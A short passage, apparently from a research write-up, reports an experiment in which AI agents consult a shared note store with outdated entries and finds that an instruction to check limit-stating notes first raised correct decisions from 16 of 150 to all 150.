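Adding the date of the latest record to every note did not measurably help. Agents did better when a single sentence told them to prioritize checking notes that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options. In a store with three such notes, the number of decisions matching the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. The outdated warning was about the most tempting option, so the rule might do worse when the outdated note is about something else. The rule covers request limits, so an agent following it would probably have checked the limit of 100 before sending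 anything. But it could have learned the real limit only through a link to the service's documentation, which A's note never had.
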